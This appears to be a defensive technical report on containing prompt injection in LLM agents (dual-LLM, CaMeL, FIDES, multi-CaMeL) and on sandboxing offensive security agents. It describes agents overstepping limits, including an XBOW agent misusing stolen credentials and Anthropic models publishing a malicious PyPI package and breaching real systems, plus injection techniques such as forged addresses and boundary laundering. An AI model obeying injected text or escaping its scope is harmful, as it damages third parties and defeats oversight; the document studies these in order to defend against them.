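Restricting the answers also withholds useful information. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. Its quarantined agent may return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. The design also limits the length of lists, since a long series of values could encode a hidden message. The paper presents this design as an advance on earlier ones that returned no content, though Willison's 2023 post already allowed fixed categories. Its main contribution is to combine several restricted values into one answer and test the result.

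They built three agents, each with and without the defence. The shopping agent has to judge products partly by customer reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so a single hostile review has little influence. The calendar agent receives proposed meeting times as choices from a list of slots.

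Without the defence, injections succeeded 31.7% of the time against the shopping agent, 63.0% against the calendar agent and 98.9% against the bug-fixing agent. With it, none succeeded. The shopping and calendar agents did their jobs as well as before, but the bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Programmers explain bugs in ordinary prose, much of which doesn't fit into numbers and categories.

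To recover some of this information, the researchers had a planner write three repair plans in plain language without seeing the bug report. A quarantined model that had read the report then picked the best plan and returned only its number. The privileged agent could safely read that plan because the planner never saw the attacker's text. A SOC could do something similar with response plans its staff have written in advance.

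Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a suitable answer format for the bug-fixing agent. They also acknowledge that false information can still mislead the privileged agent. Triage is more like bug fixing than scheduling, because the detail that reveals an attack may be one nobody thought to put on the list. A SOC that adopts a narrow channel should therefore expect its agent to miss some things a single model would notice.

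### ConductorOne's access-request agents

ConductorOne, whose software manages access to companies' systems, uses the pattern for agents that approve or deny access requests. Querna writes in *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* that one bad approval could expose a company's entire environment.

When an employee requests access to a customer database and types a reason, ConductorOne labels that text "low trust", along with display names, descriptions of access rights and data from other companies. Only ConductorOne's own code and settings approved by an administrator count as "high trust". A quarantined agent reads the employee's reason and usually converts it into a choice from a fixed list. A privileged agent then approves, denies or reassigns the request. If the employee demands immediate approval, the system is meant to record that someone considers the request urgent and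 discard the demand.

The quarantined agent cannot approve anything because the approval tool, as Querna puts it, "doesn't exist in its world". Each privileged agent has a fixed set of tools and its own identity, with permissions that the customer can review and revoke. The system logs what the agents do and passes a case to a person when an agent can't complete it.

Willison described one quarantined model, while ConductorOne runs many, each with a narrow job such as summarising a reason or extracting fields from another company's data. This probably helps, since each model handles less information. ConductorOne also departs from Willison's design in a riskier way, by giving the privileged agent a summary when a choice from a list isn't enough. Querna describes this summary as "a cleaned reduction" of the original. The privileged agent never sees the employee's exact words, but a paraphrase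 can still carry an instruction, which is why Willison ruled out free text.

Customers can add their own instructions, such as never to approve contractors' access to live systems. Querna says these can only tighten the agent's basic rules. But they are still instructions to a model, and the experiment by Barbieri and colleagues suggests that a rule this important belongs in code. Querna describes how one company built the pattern into a security product but reports no test results, so the account doesn't show how often its agents approve the wrong request.

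### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from companies and universities including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, include Willison's pattern among six ways to limit what a prompt injection can do. They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
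|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted content | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
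| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model plans and acts | The quarantined model's answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Steps that come before the removal |

The patterns overlap, since map-reduce is a special case of dual LLM. CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. All six patterns work by giving up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They accept that models may get better at resisting injections, but expect that resistance to remain fallible. Dongol cites later research that supports their caution,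 in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences against injections and similar attacks.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat. It applies the dual-LLM pattern in five of its ten case studies, none of which is a SOC agent. According to the paper, the pattern should reduce an email and calendar assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the assistant's actions should follow from the user's request and not from what a stranger wrote. A triage agent can't work that way, because the content of the suspicious email determines what it should do next.

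The résumé-screening example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is closer to triage. A quarantined model reads each résumé, and a dishonest applicant may trick it into reporting too many years of experience. They suggest showing the user which passages support each answer. A SOC could go further and require evidence from outside the email before its agent closes an alert, such as sign-in records that show no unusual activity. The sender would then have to deceive the quarantined model and leave no trace in those records.

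## CaMeL: tracking where data came from before an agent acts

Willison's pattern keeps an attacker's text away from the model that plans, but the plan still runs on data the attacker may have written. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), illustrates this gap with an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.

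Hidden text in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent would then send the document to the attacker.

The paper's solution is CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It keeps the two models and records where each value came from and who may read it. Ordinary code checks these records before every tool call.

### From request to tool call

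The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. A simplified plan for Bob's document could look like this:

```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
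send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The model writes the whole program before any of it runs, and never receives the notes, the address or the document. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program step by step and labels every value.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of label. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "readers" record who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. If several colleagues can edit the meeting notes, the labels in the example would look roughly like this:

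| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that several people can edit | People with access to the notes |
| `name`, `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | People with access to the notes |
| `document` | The company's drive, and the notes that supplied its name | People with access to both |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the requested call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In Willison's similar example, the agent may always fetch an email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If it doesn't recognise the address, it can ask the user. A second rule could require the recipient to be one of the document's permitted readers. Either rule would stop the document from going to a stranger.

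The policy can't distinguish Bob's real address from a forged one, because both would come from the same notes and have the same labels. It can only check the address against those the user already trusts. If Bob is a new client, the user has to approve the email even when nobody has tampered with anything. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests wear users down.

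A security team could apply the same idea to an agent that disables accounts. The policy might reject an account name taken from a suspicious email but accept one from the company's sign-in records. This example is an inference from the design, and none of the tests described below covers it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most measurements of CaMeL use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace or travel service. In the security tests, some of the data it reads contains instructions injected by an attacker, such as to send the attacker money. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

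CaMeL's designers write that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses the two injections that still succeeded in the designers' evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. The designers consider that case outside CaMeL's threat model because the user had told the agent to obey the text.

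Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, both with its policies off and with them on. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
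| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all of these attacks even without the policies. Adding the policies stopped the last few, but the agent then completed only a little over half as many tasks. Many of the attacks were also easy to stop, because for 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would never include the tool the attacker needed.

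Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own, but researchers who build on CaMeL found a similar drawback. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with no attacks, CaMeL completed 49. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Policies account for most of the other failures.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL's median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent's. The paper's own defence, a filter that cleans up tool results, used only about half the undefended agent's input tokens but nearly as many output tokens as CaMeL. The filter did as well as CaMeL or better against the benchmark's attacks, but it offers no guarantee against other attacks.

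### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, also labels data, but its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, whereas CaMeL's writes the whole program at the start. FIDES's planner can therefore react to whatever it is allowed to see.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a list of permitted readers. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cho may read one file, and Ben, Cho and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a summary of both.

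The planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, also has a label. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. The planner can still see trusted fields. In the banking tasks, for example, it can see a payment's amount and date but not its description.

To get information about a hidden value, the planner can open the variable or get a restricted answer from a quarantined model, as Archestra's agents do. Opening the variable makes the planner's context untrusted, so the policy blocks consequential tool calls from then on. A policy may let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, because an attacker can influence only one bit.

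The strictest policy allows a consequential tool call only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arg₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argₙ) = T

where ℓ is a label and ⊔ combines labels by keeping the least trusted one. The decision to make the call and every value in it must therefore be trusted. A second policy requires everyone who will receive the information to be among its permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

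| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

No injections succeeded against either agent when the policies were on, after the researchers discounted cases that the benchmark misjudged, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without policies. FIDES's contribution is to keep the agent more useful under those policies. It completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, while the ordinary agent completed 42% under the same policies and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent doubled to 16 percentage points.

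The perfect security score depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, an injection there can reach the planner.

### Leaks through the plan's branches

A plan can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. Suppose it sends a fixed message to an outsider only if an account balance exceeds some amount. The message doesn't contain the balance, but the outsider learns something about it from whether the message arrives. To prevent such leaks, CaMeL's interpreter has a strict mode that applies the condition's labels to everything inside the branch. The message then counts as derived from the balance, so the policy can block it.

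Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this protection. First, the interpreter only updates labels for steps that run. If a secret condition causes the plan to skip a step, the values that step would have changed keep their public labels, even though the lack of change reveals the condition. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. Second, when a policy blocks a plan, CaMeL's planner tries again in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track. Whether the policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so each retry can leak another bit. A single bit rarely matters, but many retries could reveal the whole secret.

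Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), including CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, extend the system to several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They accept that their version inherits the first gap and call fixing it important future work. The second gap doesn't affect their version because it never retries a failed plan.

FIDES deliberately does not prevent this kind of leak. It tracks the direct movement of data, but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would be impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

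### What the formal proofs cover

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee without such gaps. In work first released in February 2026, they designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a theorem about all programs in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and checked the proof with the software Lean; CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

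The theorem concerns two runs that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see. The observer must get the same results from both, except that one run might fail to finish where the other succeeds. Since models behave randomly, the comparison is between probabilities:

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Δ is the difference between the two distributions of visible results, and d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the first and second runs never finish. If both runs fail to finish 2% of the time, the distributions can differ by at most two percentage points.

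They also built an agent called Randori in this language. It tests its plan on simulated data until the plan works, and only then runs it on the real data, which avoids the retry problem. Using GPT-5.2, and with Randori's checks switched on, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both in the case where the user tells the agent to pay whatever a file specifies.

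The comparison with CaMeL is not quite fair, because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's planner may also "endorse" chosen data, which means treating data from an untrusted source as trusted. With Qwen3.7-plus, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 when the planner was not allowed to do this. When the planner endorses data, the proof still guarantees that secrets are protected, but not that an attacker can't influence the agent's actions through that data. The proof also assumes that developers label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

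In November 2026, Dongol asked what an injection can leak beyond what an agent already leaks by design. The proofs compare the agent with a reference copy that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who uses injections can't tell apart any two secrets that they couldn't tell apart with the reference copy. An assistant meant to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, although a stricter definition would reject it.

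Dongol's main result, the "fence theorem", is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Relative security doesn't measure usefulness, since an agent that can't do anything is also relatively secure.

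In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the next use of a tool, and an injected call may use up that approval before the planned call does. Approving the exact content of the call prevents this, although an attacker who can observe timing may still learn something. This suggests that an analyst should approve disabling a particular account, not just the next use of the "disable account" tool.

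The work leaves out much of what a SOC agent does. It doesn't cover injections that cause an action without leaking data, such as disabling the wrong account. It also excludes multi-agent systems, agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as log search.

### Agents that operate a computer

CaMeL was designed for tools with clear names and inputs, such as `send_email`. Some agents instead look at a screen and click, and they normally check the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with CaMeL, has the planner write the whole plan without seeing the screen.

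The plan has to cover what might appear on the screen. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second call to a quarantined model checks the description against a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter uses the yes-or-no answer to pick a branch that the planner has already written. These plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Around half of a plan is fallbacks that go unused in any given run.

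Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks. With it, the agent completed 62 of those within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. Reaching 57% therefore requires some way to identify the successful attempt.

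This version also lacks part of CaMeL's protection. A click at a given point on a screen could delete a file or close a menu, so a policy can't separate safe clicks from harmful ones without information about what is there. The researchers therefore ran the system without policies and tried two other checks. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other compares it with a second model's answer. Neither check reliably stopped attackers who controlled an advertisement from steering the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan.

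Planning everything in advance saved money compared with consulting the planner at every step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

### Several agents working together

Products such as Microsoft Perception divide security work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. They built a system in which a CaMeL orchestrator directed two other CaMeL agents, one that searched a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. The orchestrator received an injection from the database as untrusted data, which its planner never saw. But the orchestrator's program then inserted that data into its instructions to the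 messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the instructions as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving planner.

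They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among specialised agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The two forms of CaMeL differed little in this test, but every attack that got past the per-agent form involved boundary laundering, so an attacker who targeted that weakness would probably succeed more often.

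The average without CaMeL combines very different results, since attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to their target, and participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. AgentDojo may therefore be too easy to show how much protection CaMeL adds to the newest models.

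On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points, plus another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. All these tests ran without policies, which would probably block more tasks.

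By inference, a SOC has the same problem if its triage agent writes its findings as prose and its response agent treats that prose as instructions. None of these studies tested such a system.

### When the evidence decides the next step

The plan for sending Bob's document is the same whatever the meeting notes contain, but the next step in an investigation usually depends on what the agent finds. If a suspicious email links to a fake login page, the agent should look for employees who entered their passwords. If it has a malicious attachment, the agent should look for machines that opened the file. CaMeL's planner has to choose between these searches without reading the email.

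Costa and colleagues define the distinction precisely. A task *t* is data independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

where D is the set of states the data could be in, and ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task in state d. At least one sequence of actions must work in every state. If none does, the task is data dependent, and the planner has to find out something about the data before it can act.

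They classify only about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data dependent, so the benchmark provides little evidence about this weakness. Nearly all of these are in the banking and Slack settings, where they make up more than 40% of the tasks. Policies also reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate the most in those two settings.

The test closest to real security work avoids the problem altogether. Nikolaou and colleagues simulated a junior SOC analyst to evaluate CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL that examines the whole plan before it runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of possible steps and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path, to test rules about their order. One of the rules, slightly shortened, is

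AG(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested)

This means that on every path (A) and at every point (G), the agent may isolate a machine only if it has already requested approval. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, and the planner uses it to repair the plan.

The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one in which the quarantined model's output determined which internet address to block. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, but it does show that labels alone can't enforce a procedure such as opening a ticket before isolating a machine. A plan can also pass the approval rule by requesting approval, even if no one grants it.

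The safe plan has no branches, so it checks the sender and scans the attachments, then isolates the machine regardless of the results. A real analyst would isolate the machine only if the evidence justified it, so the test doesn't show whether CaMeL can handle an investigation.

One answer is to write all the branches in advance, as Foerster and colleagues do. They call data dependency the main limit on their approach, but argue that many tasks depend less on the data than they seem to, because the same routines recur and better planners can anticipate more of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise find that stronger models lose less from CaMeL's restrictions, although most of the remaining failures come from committing to a plan before seeing any data. In some of these, an agent couldn't find the records it was looking for and returned records for a different machine or period, and the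 plan continued with them. An investigating agent that made this mistake with logs could wrongly clear a machine.

An intruder is less predictable than office software, which makes a security investigation harder to plan in advance. If an investigation has five steps with three possible outcomes each, a plan that treats every combination separately needs 3⁵ = 243 paths. Many would merge in practice, but in security the important case is often an unusual one that no one anticipated.

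A planner can avoid listing the cases by writing a plan general enough to follow any evidence, but this undermines the protection because an attacker who controls the evidence can then steer the agent. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies and asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The planner had to write its plan without seeing the file's contents, so it wrote a loop that could call any tool the instructions required. The plan was fixed in advance, but whoever wrote the file could still decide what the agent did.

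FIDES offers a compromise, because its planner can choose the next step based on a restricted answer. But Costa and colleagues left such answers out of their AgentDojo test, so their results don't show how well the method works.

FIDES's other option, in which the agent opens the untrusted text and gives up consequential tools, may suit a SOC better. The agent could read all the evidence and search the logs freely, but once it had opened the suspicious email, it could no longer disable accounts or isolate machines. It would then choose from a short list of responses and pass its choice to an analyst or a second agent. This is an inference from the designs of FIDES and Dongol's fence, and no source has tested it on an investigation. The agent could follow unexpected leads without letting the email's author call the response tools directly. But the author could still mislead it into choosing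 the wrong response, so the choice would still need evidence from outside the email.

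## Sandboxes for agents that test security: CrowdStrike, XBOW and Anthropic

An agent that tests a company's defences has to attack them, so it needs powerful tools, while an agent that investigates suspicious emails can do much of its job without such tools. Companies have long paid people to do this kind of testing, known as penetration testing. The tester tries to break in with the owner's permission and reports the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. An agent with only harmless tools would miss many of those weaknesses.

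A security test differs from a crime mainly in that the system's owner has agreed to it. Because the same command can be legitimate on one system and illegal on another, a short list of permitted actions is less useful for a testing agent than for a SOC agent. The controls mainly have to limit where the agent can act. Testers call the agreed set of targets the scope.

An agent can leave the scope of a test by continuing its attack. *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident*, by XBOW, a company that sells autonomous penetration testing, describes an example from its own lab. Staff were trying out a feature that explores what an attacker could do after finding a weakness, and they forgot to turn on the safety controls. The agent broke into a system and collected credentials. Because nobody had told it to stop, it then used them to map the users and channels of a Slack workspace, and looked for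 anything exposed in a cloud account.

### The layers of a sandbox

In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes three kinds of limits on an agent: limits on its tools, on its access to the host (the computer that runs the sandbox) and on its access to the network. AISI's harness, the software that controls the agent, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the agent can't simply edit the harness.

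In practice, engineers build these limits in layers, and each layer depends on an assumption.

| Layer | What it restricts | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Process and container | Which programs the agent can see, and what it can ask of the operating system | The operating system has no flaw that lets the agent out |
| Virtual machine | Access to the host and to other work running on it | The software that runs virtual machines has no such flaw |
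| File access | Which folders the agent can read or change | Those folders hold nothing the agent shouldn't have |
| Outbound network rules | Which outside systems the agent can contact | All traffic passes through the rules, and the permitted destinations are safe |
| Credentials | Which accounts and services the agent can use | Each credential gives access only to what the task needs |
| Time and spending limits | How long the agent runs and how much it consumes | Serious harm would take longer or cost more than the limit |

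A container separates a group of programs from the rest of a machine, but all the containers on that machine share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. If an agent breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine, it is still in the virtual machine, which staff can inspect and delete. AISI's toolkit supports both, and AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests.

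The strictest network rules, called "default deny", block every destination except those on a list. Traffic usually passes through a proxy, a program that checks each request against the list and records it. The proxy can also add a password or key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. The agent can then use a service without holding the key, so it can't copy the key elsewhere. It can still misuse the service, because the proxy will add the key to harmful requests as well as useful ones.

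### CrowdStrike's seven layers

The security company CrowdStrike uses agents to find vulnerabilities, develop attacks and imitate real intruders. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, published in August 2026, describes how the company confines them. The document defines "escape" to include breaking out of the sandbox, sending data to an outside machine, publishing code, stealing credentials, wiping disks and running up huge bills. A break-out that is a deliberate part of an exercise doesn't count.

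Four of the seven layers are nested. The outermost is a separate network with default-deny rules. Inside it is a virtual machine, then containers. The innermost layer is a program called ward, which confines the agent to specified folders and network addresses. A supervisor outside the sandbox applies ward before any of the agent's code runs, and the operating system enforces it. After that, neither the agent nor the harness can widen the running process's permissions. If ward can't load its settings, it fails closed.

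Two more layers check what the agent asks for. One examines tool calls and their arguments, and rejects any tool that isn't on an approved list. The other, Baywatch, examines every typed command and allows it, allows and logs it, sends it to a person, or denies it. The seventh layer limits time, spending, computing power and the number of requests.

CrowdStrike publishes the rules behind these decisions in much more detail than vendors of SOC agents do. Agents may build and run code locally, but they may not publish software packages, log in to remote machines or send data to outside addresses by command. Installing system software, deleting large folders and raising a spending limit need a person's approval, and the system denies the request if nobody answers in time.

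If an agent tries to upload a package to a public site, Baywatch should reject the command. But Baywatch looks for known patterns, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that an unfamiliar command could get past it. In that case, ward's proxy should refuse the connection because the site isn't on its list of allowed sites. If ward also failed, the network's rules should still block the traffic. The agent also receives the rules in its prompt, but only so that it doesn't waste time on forbidden actions.

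The layers are only partly independent, although CrowdStrike calls them independent. The same operator can approve weaker container settings, wider file access and a higher spending limit, so one careless operator could loosen three layers in a single run. The virtual machine and the outer network rules would still hold.

CrowdStrike says that none of its offensive agents has escaped so far, but not how many runs this covers, which models it used or how hard the agents tried to escape. The number of runs matters because if an agent never escapes in *n* independent runs, the true escape rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 10% after 30 runs and 0.1% after 3,000. The company also says that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so the lack of escapes can't be credited to all seven. It mentions automated tests of the controls but publishes no results. The account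 is therefore good evidence of how to design such a sandbox but only weak evidence of how well this one works.

### XBOW's network boundary

CrowdStrike replaces anything resembling a live system with a simulation. XBOW can't do that, because its customers pay it to attack their real applications while people are using them.

Before a test begins, XBOW's software finds the domains the customer's application uses. According to XBOW's product documentation, the software labels the customer's own domains "Attackable" and other companies' domains "Allow visit". It can also mark individual pages as "Auth-only", which lets the agent log in there but not attack, or as "Blocked". Customers can correct the labels and protect sensitive pages, such as those that delete accounts or take payments.

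XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible* explains how the company enforces these labels. XBOW locks the scope when the test starts, and the agent can't extend it. All of the agent's traffic goes through a proxy. When the agent looks up the address of a domain outside the scope, it receives the answer "BLOCKED" and can't connect. The proxy also limits how fast each agent sends requests and logs everything the agent sends.

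A network rule can't detect whether a request to a permitted site will damage that site. XBOW therefore has a separate model, the Guardian, review each action before it runs. The Guardian receives the proposed action but not the agent's reasons for it, so those reasons can't sway its decision. Fixed rules then check for known destructive commands. Other fixed rules pause the test if the customer's site stops responding, and XBOW shuts down any agent that keeps proposing unsafe actions.

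The labelling is the weak point, because the proxy will let an attack through if the software or the customer marks another company's domain as "Attackable". The Guardian might notice, but it relies on a model's judgement, so XBOW's statement that the agent can't convince or bypass it is too strong. In its documentation, XBOW is more cautious and describes the fixed rules as a backup in case the model misjudges a command.

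XBOW publishes figures on successful attacks, but not on how often its agents try to leave the scope or how often a control misses those attempts. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, reports that XBOW's agents submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities over two years through HackerOne, a site where companies receive such reports. This shows that the agents are capable, which makes the boundary more important, but it doesn't show that the boundary keeps them in scope. XBOW's *Frontier Models. Production Guardrails* advertises a talk by Ziegler that will include near misses and production data, but the advertisement contains no numbers.

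### Anthropic's open connection

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises, built by an outside partner, Irregular, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, it had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, since the purpose was to measure what they could do.

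In one run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, but 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

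Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed 141,006 old runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox. The review found two other incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the other, an unreleased research model broke into a third party's system. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. CrowdStrike says that no agent has escaped, but it could also have missed one.

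XBOW argues that its own agents could never have uploaded the package, because PyPI's address "would never resolve". CrowdStrike's rules would also have blocked the upload at several points. Both claims are plausible, but they assume the settings are correct. Before July, Anthropic and Irregular would also have described their environment as closed. A company has to test a network rule from inside the sandbox before relying on it.

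Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Its cybersecurity tests now have no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Staff verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, they have the model try to break out under close supervision and check that the exercise has a solution. A classifier monitors each run, and if it detects an escape attempt or an unexpected connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked outside partners to follow the same practices when they test its unreleased models without the usual filters.

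### Instructions compared with enforcement

XBOW concludes from these incidents that stating a limit in a prompt is no substitute for enforcing it in the network. The SOCpilot experiment supported a similar conclusion about approval rules. The general reason, according to Brooker (2026), is that people use agents precisely for their ability to find routes that nobody planned.

The PyPI incident supports XBOW's conclusion less than it seems to, because Anthropic never told the model its limits. The prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. When Mythos 5 reached the real internet, it mostly explained the connection in its written reasoning as part of the simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing such a package on the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded that this PyPI was probably fake. The false statement may have made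 that conclusion easier to reach. Anthropic now wants prompts to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no internet.

In September, Anthropic published experiments that test the effect of instructions more directly. The researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points shortly before its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action.

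| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

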